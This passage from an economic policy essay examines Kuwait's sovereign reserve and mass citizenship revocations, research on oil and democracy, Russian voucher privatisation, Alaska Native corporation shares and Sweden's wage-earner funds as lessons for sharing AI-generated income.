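Kuwait's rules were much stricter on paper. The 1976 decree-law, in the translation published by the Kuwait Investment Authority (2018), puts 10% of the state's revenue each year into a Future Generations Reserve, meant as a substitute for oil wealth. The reserve started with half of the state's existing savings and keeps its investment profits. Article 3 forbids lowering the 10% rate or withdrawing any money. The other 90% of revenue goes into the General Reserve Fund, from which the government pays its bills, according to a Kuwait Investment Authority presentation (2018).

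Article 3 did not bind later lawmakers. In 1998 the prime minister proposed relaxing the 10% transfer requirement in years when the state ran a deficit (MEES, *New Law Sees End To Overseas Investment By RFFG*, 1998). In 2012, when oil money was plentiful, the government planned to raise the rate to 25% (Oxford Business Group, *Kuwait*). In August 2020, after oil prices had collapsed, the National Assembly made the transfers conditional on a budget surplus (AGSIW, *Kuwait's National Assembly approves law making transfers of state revenue*, 2020). The finance ministry has also worked on a law to allow limited withdrawals from the reserve in times of need, according to Arab News. At the time of that report, the reserve held more than $580 billion abroad.

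Kuwait's elected assembly loosened a savings rule first issued by decree. An elected parliament does not automatically protect a fund, because today's voters have an interest in spending money set aside for people not yet born. Norway's parliament has been more patient, but Norway has also had more money relative to its needs.

The Kuwait Investment Authority lists only one exception to the ban on withdrawals. After Iraq invaded in August 1990, Kuwait used the reserve to pay for its liberation and reconstruction, withdrawing nearly $85 billion by the authority's account. The money was invested overseas, so the Iraqi army could not seize it, and the government could still pay its expenses after losing all its territory. This use fit the law's purpose of providing for a Kuwait without oil, because the government was without oil for some months.

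Kuwaitis receive their share of the oil income through the ordinary budget rather than from this reserve. It comes mainly as government jobs, free schooling and health care, help with housing, and cheap electricity and water, and they pay no personal income tax. Foreigners outnumber citizens by about two to one, but most of these benefits are for citizens only, which makes citizenship worth a great deal of money.

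### Losing citizenship

In May 2024 the emir dissolved the National Assembly and suspended parts of the constitution. This allowed the executive to amend the Nationality Law by decree, without a parliamentary vote or public debate, according to Women Journalists Without Chains' *Kuwait's citizenship revocation crisis*. The amendments gave broad powers to the interior ministry and to a committee that checks people's nationality. In December 2024 the government allowed officials to use "modern scientific methods" to withdraw citizenship, and later specified that these included DNA tests. New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait is stripping its people of citizenship at an unprecedented rate* cites sources who said officials have taken some samples by force.

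The withdrawals began in March 2024, before the suspension, but the numbers rose quickly from October. By August 2025 they had reached nearly 50,000, and the interior minister said the committee was reviewing every nationality file in the country (The National's *Everyone 'under review' as Kuwait revokes citizenship of nearly 50,000 people* (2025)). By 15 April 2026 a monitoring group that reads the official gazette had counted 71,059, about 4.6% of all citizens (ADHRB's *Kuwait's citizenship law overhaul amid mass revocations and growing human rights concerns* (2026)). In June the government withdrew the citizenship of another 2,192 people and of any dependants who had gained nationality through them. It gave no specific legal grounds (The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2000 people in latest crackdown* (2026)). That brings the count above 73,000.

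These totals leave out most of the spouses, children and grandchildren who lose their nationality along with the person named in the decree. ADHRB cites one Kuwaiti academic's estimate that 250,000 to 300,000 people, or 16% to 19% of citizens, could be affected when these relatives are included. The true number could be well outside this range.

Most of the people affected by the campaign are foreign-born women who became Kuwaiti by marrying a citizen. The government says it is targeting forgers, and some of the people it has caught may well have obtained citizenship by fraud. IMI Daily's *Kuwait Committee to Revoke Another 5,800 Citizenships* reported that in one batch of 5,838 cases, only 128 involved fraud and nearly all the others involved wives. The law had allowed these women to apply after fifteen years of marriage. Kuwait has abolished this route and is cancelling citizenships that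 wives received as early as 1987, according to ARY News' *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 2,193 in new decrees*.

The government can also use its power to revoke citizenship against critics. In March 2025 the interior minister said on television that Kuwaitis who live abroad and criticise prominent people at home deserve to lose citizenship they had legally acquired. *Citizens' rights continue to deteriorate as government escalates stripping of nationality*, by the Gulf Centre for Human Rights, also describes cases against former members of parliament. A person who depends on the state for a salary and a home has a strong reason to stay quiet after hearing such a remark, even if the committee never reviews their citizenship.

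Gulf News has reported that women whose citizenship the state withdrew would keep their jobs and salaries, and the government set up a committee to hear wives' complaints. But GCHR's *Regression of rights escalates amid wide ongoing campaign of stripping of nationalities* describes people losing jobs or state support, and describes the committee as not independent. Whatever people have kept is no longer an entitlement, and the government can withdraw it.

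The government kept tens of thousands of people and their descendants from benefiting from the Future Generations Reserve without abolishing it or withdrawing any money. No rule about the fund's money could have prevented this. There is little evidence that Kuwait acted to save money, but the remaining citizens have a reason not to object because they have fewer people to share with. A public fund for AI income would need to protect its list of beneficiaries as carefully as its capital, for example by giving every resident a right to payment that officials can end only after a court hearing. Even that right would have been weak protection in Kuwait, where the ruler could suspend the constitution.

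### Does oil income weaken democracy?

Norway and Kuwait differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show how oil affected either. Political scientists have therefore compared many countries. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested whether a state's reliance on oil predicted how democratic it was five years later, using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He measured reliance on oil by fuel exports as a share of GDP, and democracy on a scale from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic. The model adjusted for income, the state's previous democracy score, the Muslim share of its population, and whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

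Ross estimated that a state as reliant on oil as Kuwait, whose fuel exports were 46% of GDP, would lose about 1.5 points on its democracy score because of its oil. The predicted loss was greater in poor countries. If a country of twenty million people discovered a field that produced $10 billion of oil a year, its predicted score fell by 0.93 points with an average income of $800, but by only 0.16 points with an income of $8,000. Ross noted that large discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

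Ross considered several explanations. A government with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out jobs and favours, so people make fewer demands on it. It can also buy more soldiers and police. Or oil may make a country rich without the education and skilled jobs that give workers bargaining power. States that relied more on personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, and including taxes in the model reduced the apparent effect of oil by 17%. Including military spending reduced it by 6%. Because these reductions are small, the evidence that oil harms democracy is much clearer than the evidence of how it does so. Exports of food and other farm products had no antidemocratic effect, which fits the theory, because farming employs many people and brings the state little income of its own.

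In a footnote to the same article, Ross reports that oil was no longer statistically significant when he used fixed effects, a method that compares each country with its own past. This matters because oil states may share something else, such as a colonial history, that made them undemocratic before anyone found oil.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) pursued this objection with data going back to 1800. If oil harms democracy, they reasoned, then Venezuela should become less democratic as its oil income rises. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals, only eight showed this pattern, 19 showed the opposite, and 26 showed no clear pattern. Haber and Menaldo also found no harm from oil in their statistical models, the largest of which covered 163 countries, and in one of the main models the effect was slightly positive.

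Andersen and Ross then reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). They object that a country's own past is a poor guide to what would have happened without oil. The oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries democratised much faster in the same years, so oil may have held its producers back. Andersen and Ross also argue that two centuries of data hide a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced companies to accept better contracts. One study they cite put the government share of profits at 50% in the early 1960s and 98% by 1974.

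The dates fit this explanation. Between 1940 and 1980, countries producing at least $100 of oil a person became democratic at a rate of 1.74% a year, and other countries at 1.67%. Between 1981 and 2002, the rate was 1.56% for the oil producers and 3.70% for other countries. Over those 22 years, that gives an oil producer a 29% chance of becoming democratic, compared with 56% for other countries. When Andersen and Ross allowed for a break in Haber and Menaldo's own model, which includes fixed effects, oil had a significant negative effect on democracy for every break year they tried from 1982 to 1990.

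This is a strong reply, but Andersen and Ross say that they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause. Dictatorships fell in Latin America and eastern Europe in the 1980s and 1990s, while many of the oil states are in the Middle East, so regional politics could explain part of the gap. The effect is also modest, since by their estimate oil explains about 3% of the variation in democracy scores within oil-producing countries after 1984.

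Most later work agrees that oil helps autocrats survive. Ahmadov's *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (2013) combined the existing estimates and found a negative link between oil and democracy that varied considerably between regions and political institutions. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries and found the link when they did not account for the institutions that countries already had, which suggests that those institutions explain part of it. Studies agree much less about democracies. Ross's review of the field, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2015), reports that some studies find oil makes them more stable and others find no such benefit. *Ballots over Barrels*, by Swenson and Schmoll, reports that Guyana, which recently found a great deal of oil, has so far not changed in the way the theory predicts.

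### From oil to AI

If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger comes from money that a government does not have to raise from its citizens, and the effect depends heavily on who is in power when the money arrives. Norway had elections, courts and an income tax long before it had oil. A democracy that started to collect AI income today would be in Norway's position, and there is no strong statistical reason to expect it to collapse. AI income would probably help a dictatorship last longer. Since the effect of oil appeared only once governments took the profits from private companies, taxing or nationalising AI could strengthen an autocrat who would otherwise have to bargain with AI companies. Leaving the income with the companies also has dangers, which the oil studies do not measure.

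The comparison becomes unreliable for a state that gets almost all its income from AI. In Ross's data, fuel exports were highest in Brunei, at 48% of GDP, and were 13% of GDP in Norway. Nobody knows whether the pattern continues at 90%. Oil also replaces people in only one industry. Norway's government still needs nurses, teachers and taxpayers, and Kuwait's needs people willing to serve in its police. The argument that AI removes citizens' leverage is about a government that needs none of these people, and no oil state has come close to that. If the argument is right, estimates from oil states understate the risk.

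However, rulers may find AI income harder to capture than oil income, because an oil field stays where it is and usually belongs to the state, while an AI company can move its profits abroad. AI income also need not run out, which weakens the main reason for saving it for later generations, so a country might sensibly spend more of it right away.

Norway's fund already grows more from its investments, which include AI companies, than from new oil money. In the first half of 2026 it gained NOK 1,753 billion on these investments, about nineteen times the NOK 94 billion paid in. It owns around 1.5% of the shares in the world's listed companies, so if automation moves income from wages to shareholders anywhere, Norway receives a little of it. A country without an AI industry could buy such a stake too, but it would need a source of money like Norway's oil, and it would miss the profits of AI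 companies that never sell shares to the public.

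## Shares for every person: Russian vouchers and Alaska Native corporations

Norway's government owns shares on behalf of its people. The United States in 1971 and Russia in 1992 gave shares to people directly, which makes the shares harder for a later government to take back.

Many Russians sold their vouchers within months of receiving them. Alaska Natives were not allowed to sell their shares, and 55 years later federal law still bans sales unless a corporation's shareholders vote to allow them. The ban has kept outsiders from buying the shares, but it is hard on shareholders who need cash or want to leave. The original law also gave no shares to children born after the distribution.

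### What a voucher could buy

Anatoly Chubais took charge of privatising Russia's state companies in October 1991. The reformers wanted to move quickly, partly to win public support. *Privatizing Russia* (Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, 1993), written by advisers to the programme, describes cheap shares as the only economic reform that most people would see as clearly good for them.

Between October 1992 and January 1993, every Russian could collect a voucher from a savings bank for 25 roubles, or about five US cents. People collected almost 97% of them. Each voucher had a face value of 10,000 roubles, about $25 according to The Irish Times' *Why privatisation is still a dirty word to Russians*. Owners could use their vouchers to bid for company shares, exchange them for shares in a private voucher fund, or sell them for cash. Unused vouchers expired on 30 June 1994.

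Bidders at company auctions could pay only with vouchers. Most handed in a voucher and took however many shares it bought at the price that balanced supply and demand. If people bid 5,000 vouchers for 9,000 shares, each voucher bought 1.8 shares, the average rate in the first seven months.

The auctions covered only about 22% of the shares in an average company. Managers and workers could have blocked privatisation, so the reformers offered them shares in their own firms on generous terms. In 78% of companies, managers and workers chose a package that let them buy 51% of the shares at a very low price, usually because they feared that outsiders would otherwise take control. They then bought more. Two small surveys, covering 55 companies in all, found that managers and workers together owned averages of 61% and 70% of the shares. Managers alone held 17% in the survey that counted them separately.

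Many of these insiders were ordinary workers, so ownership was at first quite widely spread. But what people received depended on where they worked. An employee of an aluminium plant got a voucher and cheap shares in the plant, while a teacher or nurse got only the voucher, because the government did not privatise education or health care.

### Why people sold

As the programme ended in June 1994, The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out On Voucher Privatization* cited a poll in which 30% of Russians had sold their vouchers, 12% had given them away, 12% had done nothing with them, and about 46% had invested them. Lieberman and Nellis (1995), in *Russia*, counted about 40 million shareholders, or 28% of the 144 million participants. That share is lower than the 46% who said they had invested, so some of them may have had nothing left by then.

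Many people needed the money. Consumer prices rose by about 1,500% in 1992 and 900% in 1993, wiping out the savings households had built up under communism (Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman, 2017, *From Soviets to Oligarchs*). A voucher's face value was only about a sixth of a month's pay in manufacturing, based on wage figures from Boycko and colleagues. Waiting to sell was also risky, because the voucher's price in roubles stagnated from January to April 1993 while other prices soared. Anyone who waited until November could have sold for 27,000 roubles, or more than $20, but few people could have predicted that.

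Shares seemed to be worth very little as well. At auction prices up to mid-1993, all of Russian industry was worth $5 billion to $10 billion, about as much as one large American company. Divided equally among 150 million people, that would have been $33 to $67 each. ZIL, a truck maker with 103,000 employees and a large amount of land in Moscow, was worth about $16 million.

Russian manufacturers were worth about $100 per employee, compared with $100,000 in the United States. Boycko and colleagues estimated that the poor quality of Russian factories explained only a tenfold difference. They attributed the remaining hundredfold gap to buyers' expectation that other groups would take about 99% of the shareholders' wealth. Workers would take it in wages and benefits, the government in taxes, and managers by selling the company's assets cheaply to their own private businesses.

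If that was right, selling early was sensible. A share entitles its owner to part of what a company pays out, but managers can pay out nothing if no court stops them from keeping the money. Boycko and colleagues describe managers who rigged shareholder votes, refused to record share sales, and threatened to dismiss workers who voted against them. Black had hoped that mass privatisation would revive the economy. In *Russian privatization and corporate governance*, he later called the auctions "moderately honest" but blamed them for giving managers control, which let insiders enrich themselves through deals with their own companies.

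Voucher funds could have protected small investors by pooling their votes. About 500 active funds collected 23.2% of all vouchers but ended up with only 5.7% of the ownership of privatised companies, according to Galbithink's *Voucher Privatization Funds in the Russian Federation*. Funds had to bid in the open auctions, while insiders bought at much lower prices in closed sales. With 23.2% of the vouchers bidding for 22% of the shares, the funds would be expected to win about 5% of all shares, close to the actual figure. Some unlicensed funds collapsed and their directors disappeared with the money. The Irish Times reported that, ten years later, few Russians had any idea what had happened to their shares.

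The reformers had deliberately made vouchers easy to sell. Boycko and colleagues saw this as a strength, because it let investors build stakes large enough to challenge a bad manager. At ZIL's auction, for example, seven investors bought nearly all the shares on offer. A manager can easily ignore a hundred thousand shareholders with tiny stakes, so letting people sell may have improved how some companies were run, even as it concentrated their ownership.

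### Loans for shares and the new fortunes

The "loans for shares" deals that began in 1995, which many people blame for Russia's inequality, did not involve vouchers. The government was short of money and borrowed about $800 million from selected businessmen and companies, pledging shares it still held in 12 large firms. When it failed to repay by September 1996, the lenders could auction the shares, and they usually sold them to themselves. The Moscow Times' *Auctions Were Loans For Buddies* described linked bidders offering slightly more than the minimum price, while a rival lost on a technicality.

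In *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, Treisman (2010) agrees that the auctions appeared corrupt but argues that they explain only a small part of Russia's wealth inequality. The auctioned shares made up 8% to 10% of the stock market's value. At October 1995 prices, the Soviet-era managers of two oil companies, Lukoil and Surgutneftegaz, received a discount of $542 million, while the three outside businessmen who took over Yukos, Sibneft and Norilsk Nickel received $185 million. Of the 87 Russians on Forbes' 2008 list of billionaires, only eight had anything to do with the scheme.

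Counting billionaires probably understates the scheme's importance, because some of the winners became exceptionally rich. Guriev and Rachinsky's *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* lists fortunes of $24.4 billion for Mikhail Khodorkovsky of Yukos, $12.5 billion for Roman Abramovich of Sibneft, and $10.8 billion for Vladimir Potanin and Mikhail Prokhorov of Norilsk Nickel. All three companies were in the scheme. Their new owners also issued extra shares to shrink other shareholders' stakes, so people who had never sold could still lose much of what they owned.

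The new owners ran their companies well by some measures. Between 1999 and 2003, output rose by 62% at the oil companies that outside businessmen had acquired, compared with 15% at state-owned ones. Treisman credits this growth with helping Russia's recovery. But higher output does not necessarily benefit ordinary people, and the government had given up the shares that would have given it part of the profit. A public fund that owns AI companies could lose its shares in the same way during a budget crisis, unless the law forbids the government from pledging them as collateral.

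The estimates of Novokmet and colleagues show how far ownership and incomes changed:

| | Around 1990 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Net public wealth, as a share of yearly national income | about 300% | under 100% (2015) |
| Net private wealth | just over 100% | over 350% (2015) |
| Private housing | under 50% | about 200% (2015) |
| Recorded household financial assets | 70–80% | just over 70% (2008) |
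| Income share of the richest tenth | 20–25% | 45–50% (from the 1990s) |

Russian billionaires owned very little in the 1990s, but from 2005 to 2015 their wealth equaled 25% to 40% of the country's yearly national income, compared with 5% to 15% in the United States, Germany and France. Novokmet and colleagues could not estimate precisely how much the richest 10% or 1% owned, because lists of billionaires cover so few people. Vouchers cannot explain all of these changes, since inflation destroyed savings and a later boom in oil and metal prices made the owners of those industries much richer.

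Russians could own companies in 2008, yet their recorded financial assets were no larger relative to national income than in 1990. Novokmet and colleagues think the main reason is that a small group of rich Russians held their wealth offshore. They estimate that this hidden wealth had reached 85% of national income by 2015.

Housing turned out very differently. The government let tenants take ownership of their flats for free, and many waited until the late 1990s or 2000s to do so. A family can benefit from a flat by living in it, without having to trust a manager. It also has a strong reason not to sell when money is short, because it would have to find another home.

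### A settlement paid in shares

The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act, passed on 18 December 1971, settled Alaska Natives' land claims by transferring land and money to corporations they owned. Village corporations received land, and the larger regional corporations received rights to timber and underground resources. The U.S. Code's *Title 43—Public Lands* sets the money at $462.5 million from the Treasury over about ten years, plus $500 million from revenue sharing.

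The act divided Alaska into twelve regions, each with a for-profit corporation. A thirteenth region was available for Natives living outside the state. Everyone who enrolled received 100 shares in a regional corporation and could vote for its directors and receive any dividends it paid. According to *Issuing New Stock in ANCSA Corporations*, people needed at least one-quarter Alaska Native ancestry to qualify and had to apply before a deadline.

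Shareholders could leave their shares to their heirs but could not sell them or use them as security for a loan, and creditors could not seize them, even in a bankruptcy. Congress originally meant the ban to last about twenty years. On 1 January 1992, which Congress later changed to 18 December 1991, the corporations would have replaced the old shares with new ones that anyone could buy.

Congress changed this in February 1988 with *Public Law 100-241*. The ban now continues until a corporation's shareholders vote to end it. A board can propose such a vote on its own initiative no more than once every five years, according to PolicyRisk's *Duration of alienability restrictions*.

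The change mattered because people may vote differently from how they would act alone. A shareholder might want the corporation to stay in Native hands but sell her own 100 shares if she had a debt to pay, since her shares alone would not decide who controlled it. If thousands of people did the same, outsiders could take over a corporation that most of its owners wanted to keep. Under the 1988 rule, shareholders decide together whether to allow sales before anyone can sell.

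The law also limits dilution by insiders. While the ban lasts, a regional corporation may not issue new kinds of shares to a group made up mainly of its own directors, officers and employees. Russia's programme, by contrast, gave insiders the cheapest shares.

Congress can still change these rules. It rewrote the terms of the shares sixteen years after creating them, and a less friendly Congress could do so again. Shareholders would have a stronger legal case against confiscation than recipients of Alaska's oil dividend have against a cut. But a share does not guarantee any particular income, because a corporation that earns nothing may pay nothing.

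### Pooling the luck of the regions

Some regions had far more valuable resources than others, so equal numbers of shares could have produced very unequal incomes. The act therefore requires each of the twelve corporations to divide 70% of its revenue from timber and underground resources among all twelve, including itself, according to how many people originally enrolled in each region.

Suppose a region with 10% of the enrolled population earns $100 million from a mine. It keeps $30 million, pays $70 million into the pool, and gets $7 million back, ending up with $37 million. A region with the same enrolled population but no mine also receives $7 million. Each corporation has to pass on at least half of what it gets from the pool to its village corporations and to shareholders who live outside the villages.

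Sharing revenue gives a region less reason to open a mine, because the region keeps only 37 cents of each extra dollar and may have to live with the damage. But it also means that nobody's income depends entirely on one region's geology. People who receive shares in AI companies would face a similar risk, since nobody knows which companies will earn most of the profits. A pooling rule could spread the gains among the companies it covers, but it would miss any successful company founded outside the pool. The Alaskan rule has a similar gap, because it leaves out the thirteenth corporation and, since 1998, revenue from sand, gravel and similar materials.

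### Children born after the distribution

A child born on 17 December 1971 could receive 100 shares, while a child born two days later could get shares only by inheritance or as a gift from a relative.

Inheritance divides a fixed number of shares very unevenly. Suppose Anna receives 100 shares in 1971, nobody her family marries owns any, and each parent leaves their shares equally to their children:

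- Anna has three children, Ben, Clara and David, who inherit 33.3 shares each.
- Ben has one child, who inherits all 33.3 of his shares. Clara has four children, who inherit 8.3 each.
- David has no children and leaves his shares equally to his five nieces and nephews, who get 6.7 each.

Ben's child ends up with 40 shares and each of Clara's children with 15. Nobody has sold anything or made a bad decision, but Ben's child now receives a dividend almost three times as large as each cousin's. The average holding has fallen from 100 shares to 20, so the corporation would have to pay five times as much per share for the average grandchild to receive what Anna did. If the people who married into the family had brought shares of their own, the average would have fallen less.

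Anna's children may also wait a long time for shares. If she lives to ninety and gives none of hers away, her daughter might be over sixty before she owns any. A scheme meant to replace wages would leave people without an income for most of their adult lives if it worked this way.

A spouse or child who is neither a Native nor a descendant of one can inherit shares and receive income from them, but cannot vote them. The 1988 law lets a corporation buy back such shares at fair value in some cases, if its shareholders have authorised it.

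The same law lets regional corporations issue up to 100 new shares to each Native born after the original date, and in 1992 Congress extended this to descendants of Natives born after that date. A corporation can give the shares away. It can also make them expire when their owner dies, limit their voting rights, or forbid their owner to give them to relatives. Existing shareholders have to approve issuing the shares, which usually reduces their own payments.

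For example, a corporation with 1,000 shareholders might pay $1 million a year in dividends, or $1,000 each. If it gives full shares to 1,000 younger people, everyone receives $500. A couple who both own shares and have two children still receive $2,000 as a family. With four children, the family's total rises to $3,000, and with none it falls to $1,000. Older people without children would therefore lose the most from admitting a new generation, and the people who would gain the most cannot vote. Congress gave existing shareholders some protection by letting them deny new shareholders the right to certain payments from resource revenue.

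Shares that expire at death could solve most of this problem. If a corporation gave everyone 100 shares at birth and cancelled them at death, each living member would have the same number, whatever the size of their family. Payments per person would fall only if membership grew faster than profits. Parents could not leave their shares to their children, but the children would have their own. The Alaskan law permits corporations to attach this condition to new shares, while the original shares continue to pass by inheritance.

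### What a ban on selling costs

The ban on selling shares protects Alaska Native shareholders from selling cheaply in a crisis, as many Russians did. But it also means that a shareholder who needs money for an operation or a business cannot raise it from her shares, and one who thinks the directors are incompetent cannot sell and invest elsewhere.

The ban on selling shares also weakens the pressure on managers. When investors can trade a company's shares, its owners can see from a falling price that something is wrong, and a rival can buy enough shares to replace the board. Alaska Native corporations have no such market in their original shares. They are also exempt from federal securities laws while the ban lasts, under a provision reproduced in LBB Lawyers' *Securities laws exemption*. Shareholders still elect the directors and receive an audit report every year, but a badly run corporation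 can survive for years if they don't pay attention. Trading doesn't guarantee good management either, as people who kept their Russian shares discovered.

Congress has let shareholders sell their shares back to the corporation in some cases. Under federal law, a shareholder who votes to end the ban and loses can, in some circumstances, demand that the corporation pay for her shares. In 1995 Congress also allowed one regional corporation, Cook Inlet Region, to buy back shares from willing sellers. The corporation generally has to offer all its shareholders the same terms and cannot buy from its own officers, directors or their close relatives. It then cancels the shares, so outsiders gain no control and the remaining shareholders own a larger part of the company.

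A buy-back still has some of the dangers of a free market. The corporation's managers know more about its value than most sellers do, and poor families are likely to accept a low offer sooner than rich families. Their children inherit no shares, and the corporation may not issue shares to people born later. Limiting how much anyone can sell would reduce the damage. For example, a corporation could let people sell up to three years of future dividends in an emergency without giving up their shares.

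Current plans to give citizens shares in AI companies would need to settle these questions before distributing any. If people can sell their shares freely, many families may do so in their first hard year, and automation could make hard years common by removing their wages. Alaska's ban on selling is the better starting point for shares meant to replace wages, provided each new generation receives its own. The ban would not cover investments people buy for themselves as a safeguard, which they could still sell.

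## Sweden's wage-earner funds: company shares moved to workers and then withdrawn

In August 1975 economists at LO, Sweden's trade union confederation, proposed that companies issue new shares every year to union-controlled funds until the funds owned most of Swedish industry. Russia and the United States, by contrast, each distributed shares mainly once. Parliament passed a much weaker version of the Swedish proposal in 1983. The government elected in 1991 abolished the funds, and most of their money then went to research and venture capital.

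### Wage restraint and the profits it left behind

From the 1950s, LO bargained for equal pay for similar work, whatever each employer could afford. Suppose a car maker could pay 120 kronor an hour and a textile mill only 100. If LO agreed on 105 with both, the mill had to become more efficient or close, while the car maker kept 15 kronor an hour that its workers could have won. Meidner, the economist who led LO's work, called such gains "excess profits" in *Employee Investment Funds* (1978). The car workers' restraint enriched only the car maker's shareholders, not the textile workers. According to *From Marxist Venture to Venture Capitalists* (Westerberg, 2022), the problem was smaller in practice than in theory, because successful companies that were short of workers often paid more than the agreed wage.

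Rudolf Meidner wanted to capture these profits, make ownership less concentrated and give employees more influence over the economy. A bonus for the car workers would have reopened the pay gaps LO was trying to close, so he ruled out any scheme that created new income differences between employees. He also wanted companies to keep investing. Shares in a collective fund met both conditions, because the money stayed in the company and no group of workers gained more than another.

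Under the plan, companies with more than 50 or 100 employees would give the funds new shares worth 10–20% of their profits each year. According to OnLabor, local worker representatives would at first cast the votes for these shares, and boards appointed by the national unions would take over once the stake was large enough. LO's congress adopted the plan in June 1976. Meidner openly described its purpose to a union magazine: "We want to deprive the old capital owners of their power".

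### How many years to a majority

The speed of the transfer depended on how profitable a company was. If its yearly profit is a fraction r of the value of its shares, and it hands over a fraction a of that profit in new shares, the number of shares grows by ar a year. The funds own half the company once the number of shares has doubled, which takes n years:

(1 + ar)ⁿ = 2, so n = ln 2 / ln(1 + ar)

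With a = 20% and a profit rate of 10%, the number of shares grows by 2% a year and the funds own half of them after about 35 years. This takes 70 years at a profit rate of 5% and 18 years at 20%. Red Flag's *Sweden's 'radical' Meidner plan was a defeat of the workers*, a socialist critique, gives a similar range of 20 to 75 years.

OnLabor reports a projection that employees would gain working control of Volvo in five years and a majority of its shares within twenty. A majority in twenty years implies a profit rate of about 18%. At that rate the funds would hold only about 16% of the shares after five years, but a block of that size can control a company if thousands of small investors own the rest.

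Because the size of the transfer depended on profits, the funds would have grown fastest in the companies that gained most from automation, without anyone having to pick those companies in advance. A 2026 proposal for US AI companies also relies on a compulsory transfer of shares.

### What parliament enacted

The Social Democrats, LO's political allies, lost power in 1976. In 1978 the party and LO jointly proposed a version that kept the share transfer but covered only companies with more than 500 employees. Party leader Olof Palme considered even this version unfinished and did not want to fight the 1979 election on it. Kjell-Olof Feldt, the party's leading economist, thought it unrealistic for wage earners to own the business sector. In 1981 his group replaced the transfer with a plan for the funds to buy shares at market prices, and that year's party congress approved it.

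The Social Democrats returned to power in 1982 and passed the law in December 1983. It set up five regional funds within the state pension system, and union representatives held seven of the nine seats on each board. The money came from a payroll charge of 0.2% and a 20% tax on profits above SEK 500,000, which companies could deduct from their ordinary corporate tax. Each fund could receive up to SEK 400 million a year, and contributions would end in 1990.

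Each of the five funds could hold at most 8% of the votes in a listed company, so all five voting together could have cast at most 40%. From 1989, a lower limit reduced this combined maximum to 30%. Local unions could cast up to half of a fund's votes in their own company.

By the end of 1991 the funds had SEK 20.1 billion and owned 2.6% of the Stockholm stock market, making them its eighth largest owner. They had little say in the companies they invested in. When one fund, a large investor in the clothing company H&M, wanted to nominate a director, the majority owner refused.

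The funds did moderately well as investors. The National Audit Office found that they had earned about 5% less than a comparable share index over their lifetime. By 1991 they were also SEK 2.3 billion short of their target, which was to pay the pension system a real return of 3% a year. But they had been SEK 7.7 billion ahead of that target at the end of 1989, before share prices fell, which probably explains why Pontusson and Kuruvilla (1992), in *Swedish wage-earner funds*, judged that the funds had generally met their financial goals.

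### The employers' campaign

SAF, the Swedish employers' confederation, began its campaign against the funds in 1978 and intensified it in 1982 and 1983. It borrowed the labour movement's methods, including mass rallies. On 4 October 1983, the day parliament opened, between 75,000 and 100,000 people marched against the funds in Stockholm. Palme called the campaign the most extensive political scaremongering the country had ever seen.

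Public opinion moved in the employers' favour between September 1981 and August 1982, as opposition to the funds rose from 38% to 57% and support fell from 27% to 15%. Westerberg thinks the campaign very probably contributed. But most voters did not care strongly about the issue, ranking it sixth in importance at the 1982 election and sixteenth in 1985. The Social Democrats won both elections.

### The case against the funds

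The most serious objection to Meidner's plan was that it would give LO too much power. LO already negotiated wages for its members and was closely tied to the governing party, and under the plan it would also have controlled its members' employers. A worker in dispute with her company would have needed help from the organisation that owned it, and if she changed jobs, her next employer would probably have had the same owner. *Avveckling av löntagarfonderna*, a parliamentary motion of January 1990 by Bildt and the leaders of the two other centre-right parties, argued that the funds gave power to union organisations instead of individual employees, and that so much union ownership would undermine the market economy.

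Meidner could answer that a few wealthy families already controlled much of Swedish industry. But those families competed with each other, and none of them also negotiated on behalf of the workers.

The plan would also have taken property without compensation. Even if an investor sold no shares, her stake in a typical company would have halved in 35 years. If the company earned 10% a year, the new shares would have reduced her return to about 8%, much as a 20% profit tax would, and she would also have lost control. Unlike a levy on automation rent alone, the plan applied to all profits, so it could have discouraged companies from building new factories in Sweden.

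Bildt and his colleagues had other complaints about the funds that parliament created. Supporters had promised new capital for industry, but the funds spent over 90% of their money on existing shares. The profit tax moved money from small companies around the country to listed companies based mainly in the big cities. Supporters had also expected workers to ask for smaller pay rises once they shared in profits. Bildt and his colleagues replied that nobody would accept lower pay so that a union could buy shares, and that the gap between wage growth in Sweden and in competing countries had widened since the funds began. Local governments also had to pay the payroll charge. *Slopande av löntagarfonderna*, a Liberal motion by Sundin from the previous session, put the cost to municipalities at about SEK 130 million a year, enough for 5,000 nursery places.

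The capital was not lost, because people who sold shares to the funds could invest the proceeds elsewhere. The fear of union domination fits the 1976 plan much better than the funds themselves, which owned 2.6% of the stock market. But the criticism of the wage argument is persuasive, and automation adds another difficulty, because unions controlled the funds as representatives of employees. If a company replaced most of its staff with machines, the people who lost their jobs would have the weakest claim to a say in its fund.

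### Making the abolition permanent

The centre-right parties started planning to abolish the funds soon after they opened. *Fondavvecklingen*, a 1985 article by Björhn, a Conservative expert who worked on the plan, lists the plan's conditions. The first was that nobody should be able to revive the funds. This ruled out leaving the money in the pension system, where a later Social Democratic government could use it to start again. Returning the money to companies was impractical because many had merged or closed, and Björhn admitted that it had little political appeal.

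The group therefore proposed giving the money to the public. Every Swede over 16 who saved at least SEK 1,200 in a share fund over two years would receive about SEK 700. Feldt, by then finance minister, called this a bribe. The 1990 motion raised the maximum to SEK 1,200 for people who saved SEK 2,400. With 6.5 million people eligible, these payments would have cost at most SEK 7.8 billion of the SEK 24 billion the parties expected the funds to hold.

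Carl Bildt became prime minister in 1991 and announced the abolition on 4 October, eight years to the day after the march. Sweden was in a deep economic crisis and companies were struggling to raise capital. After long internal discussions, the government divided the money between venture capital and research instead of paying individuals. Westerberg's account gives these amounts:

| Date | SEK billion | Recipient |
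|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 6.5 | Atle and Bure, two new venture capital companies |
| 1994 | about 10 | New and existing research foundations |
| 1994 | 1.7 | Two state universities that became private foundations |
| Later in 1994 | 8 | More foundations, mainly for research |
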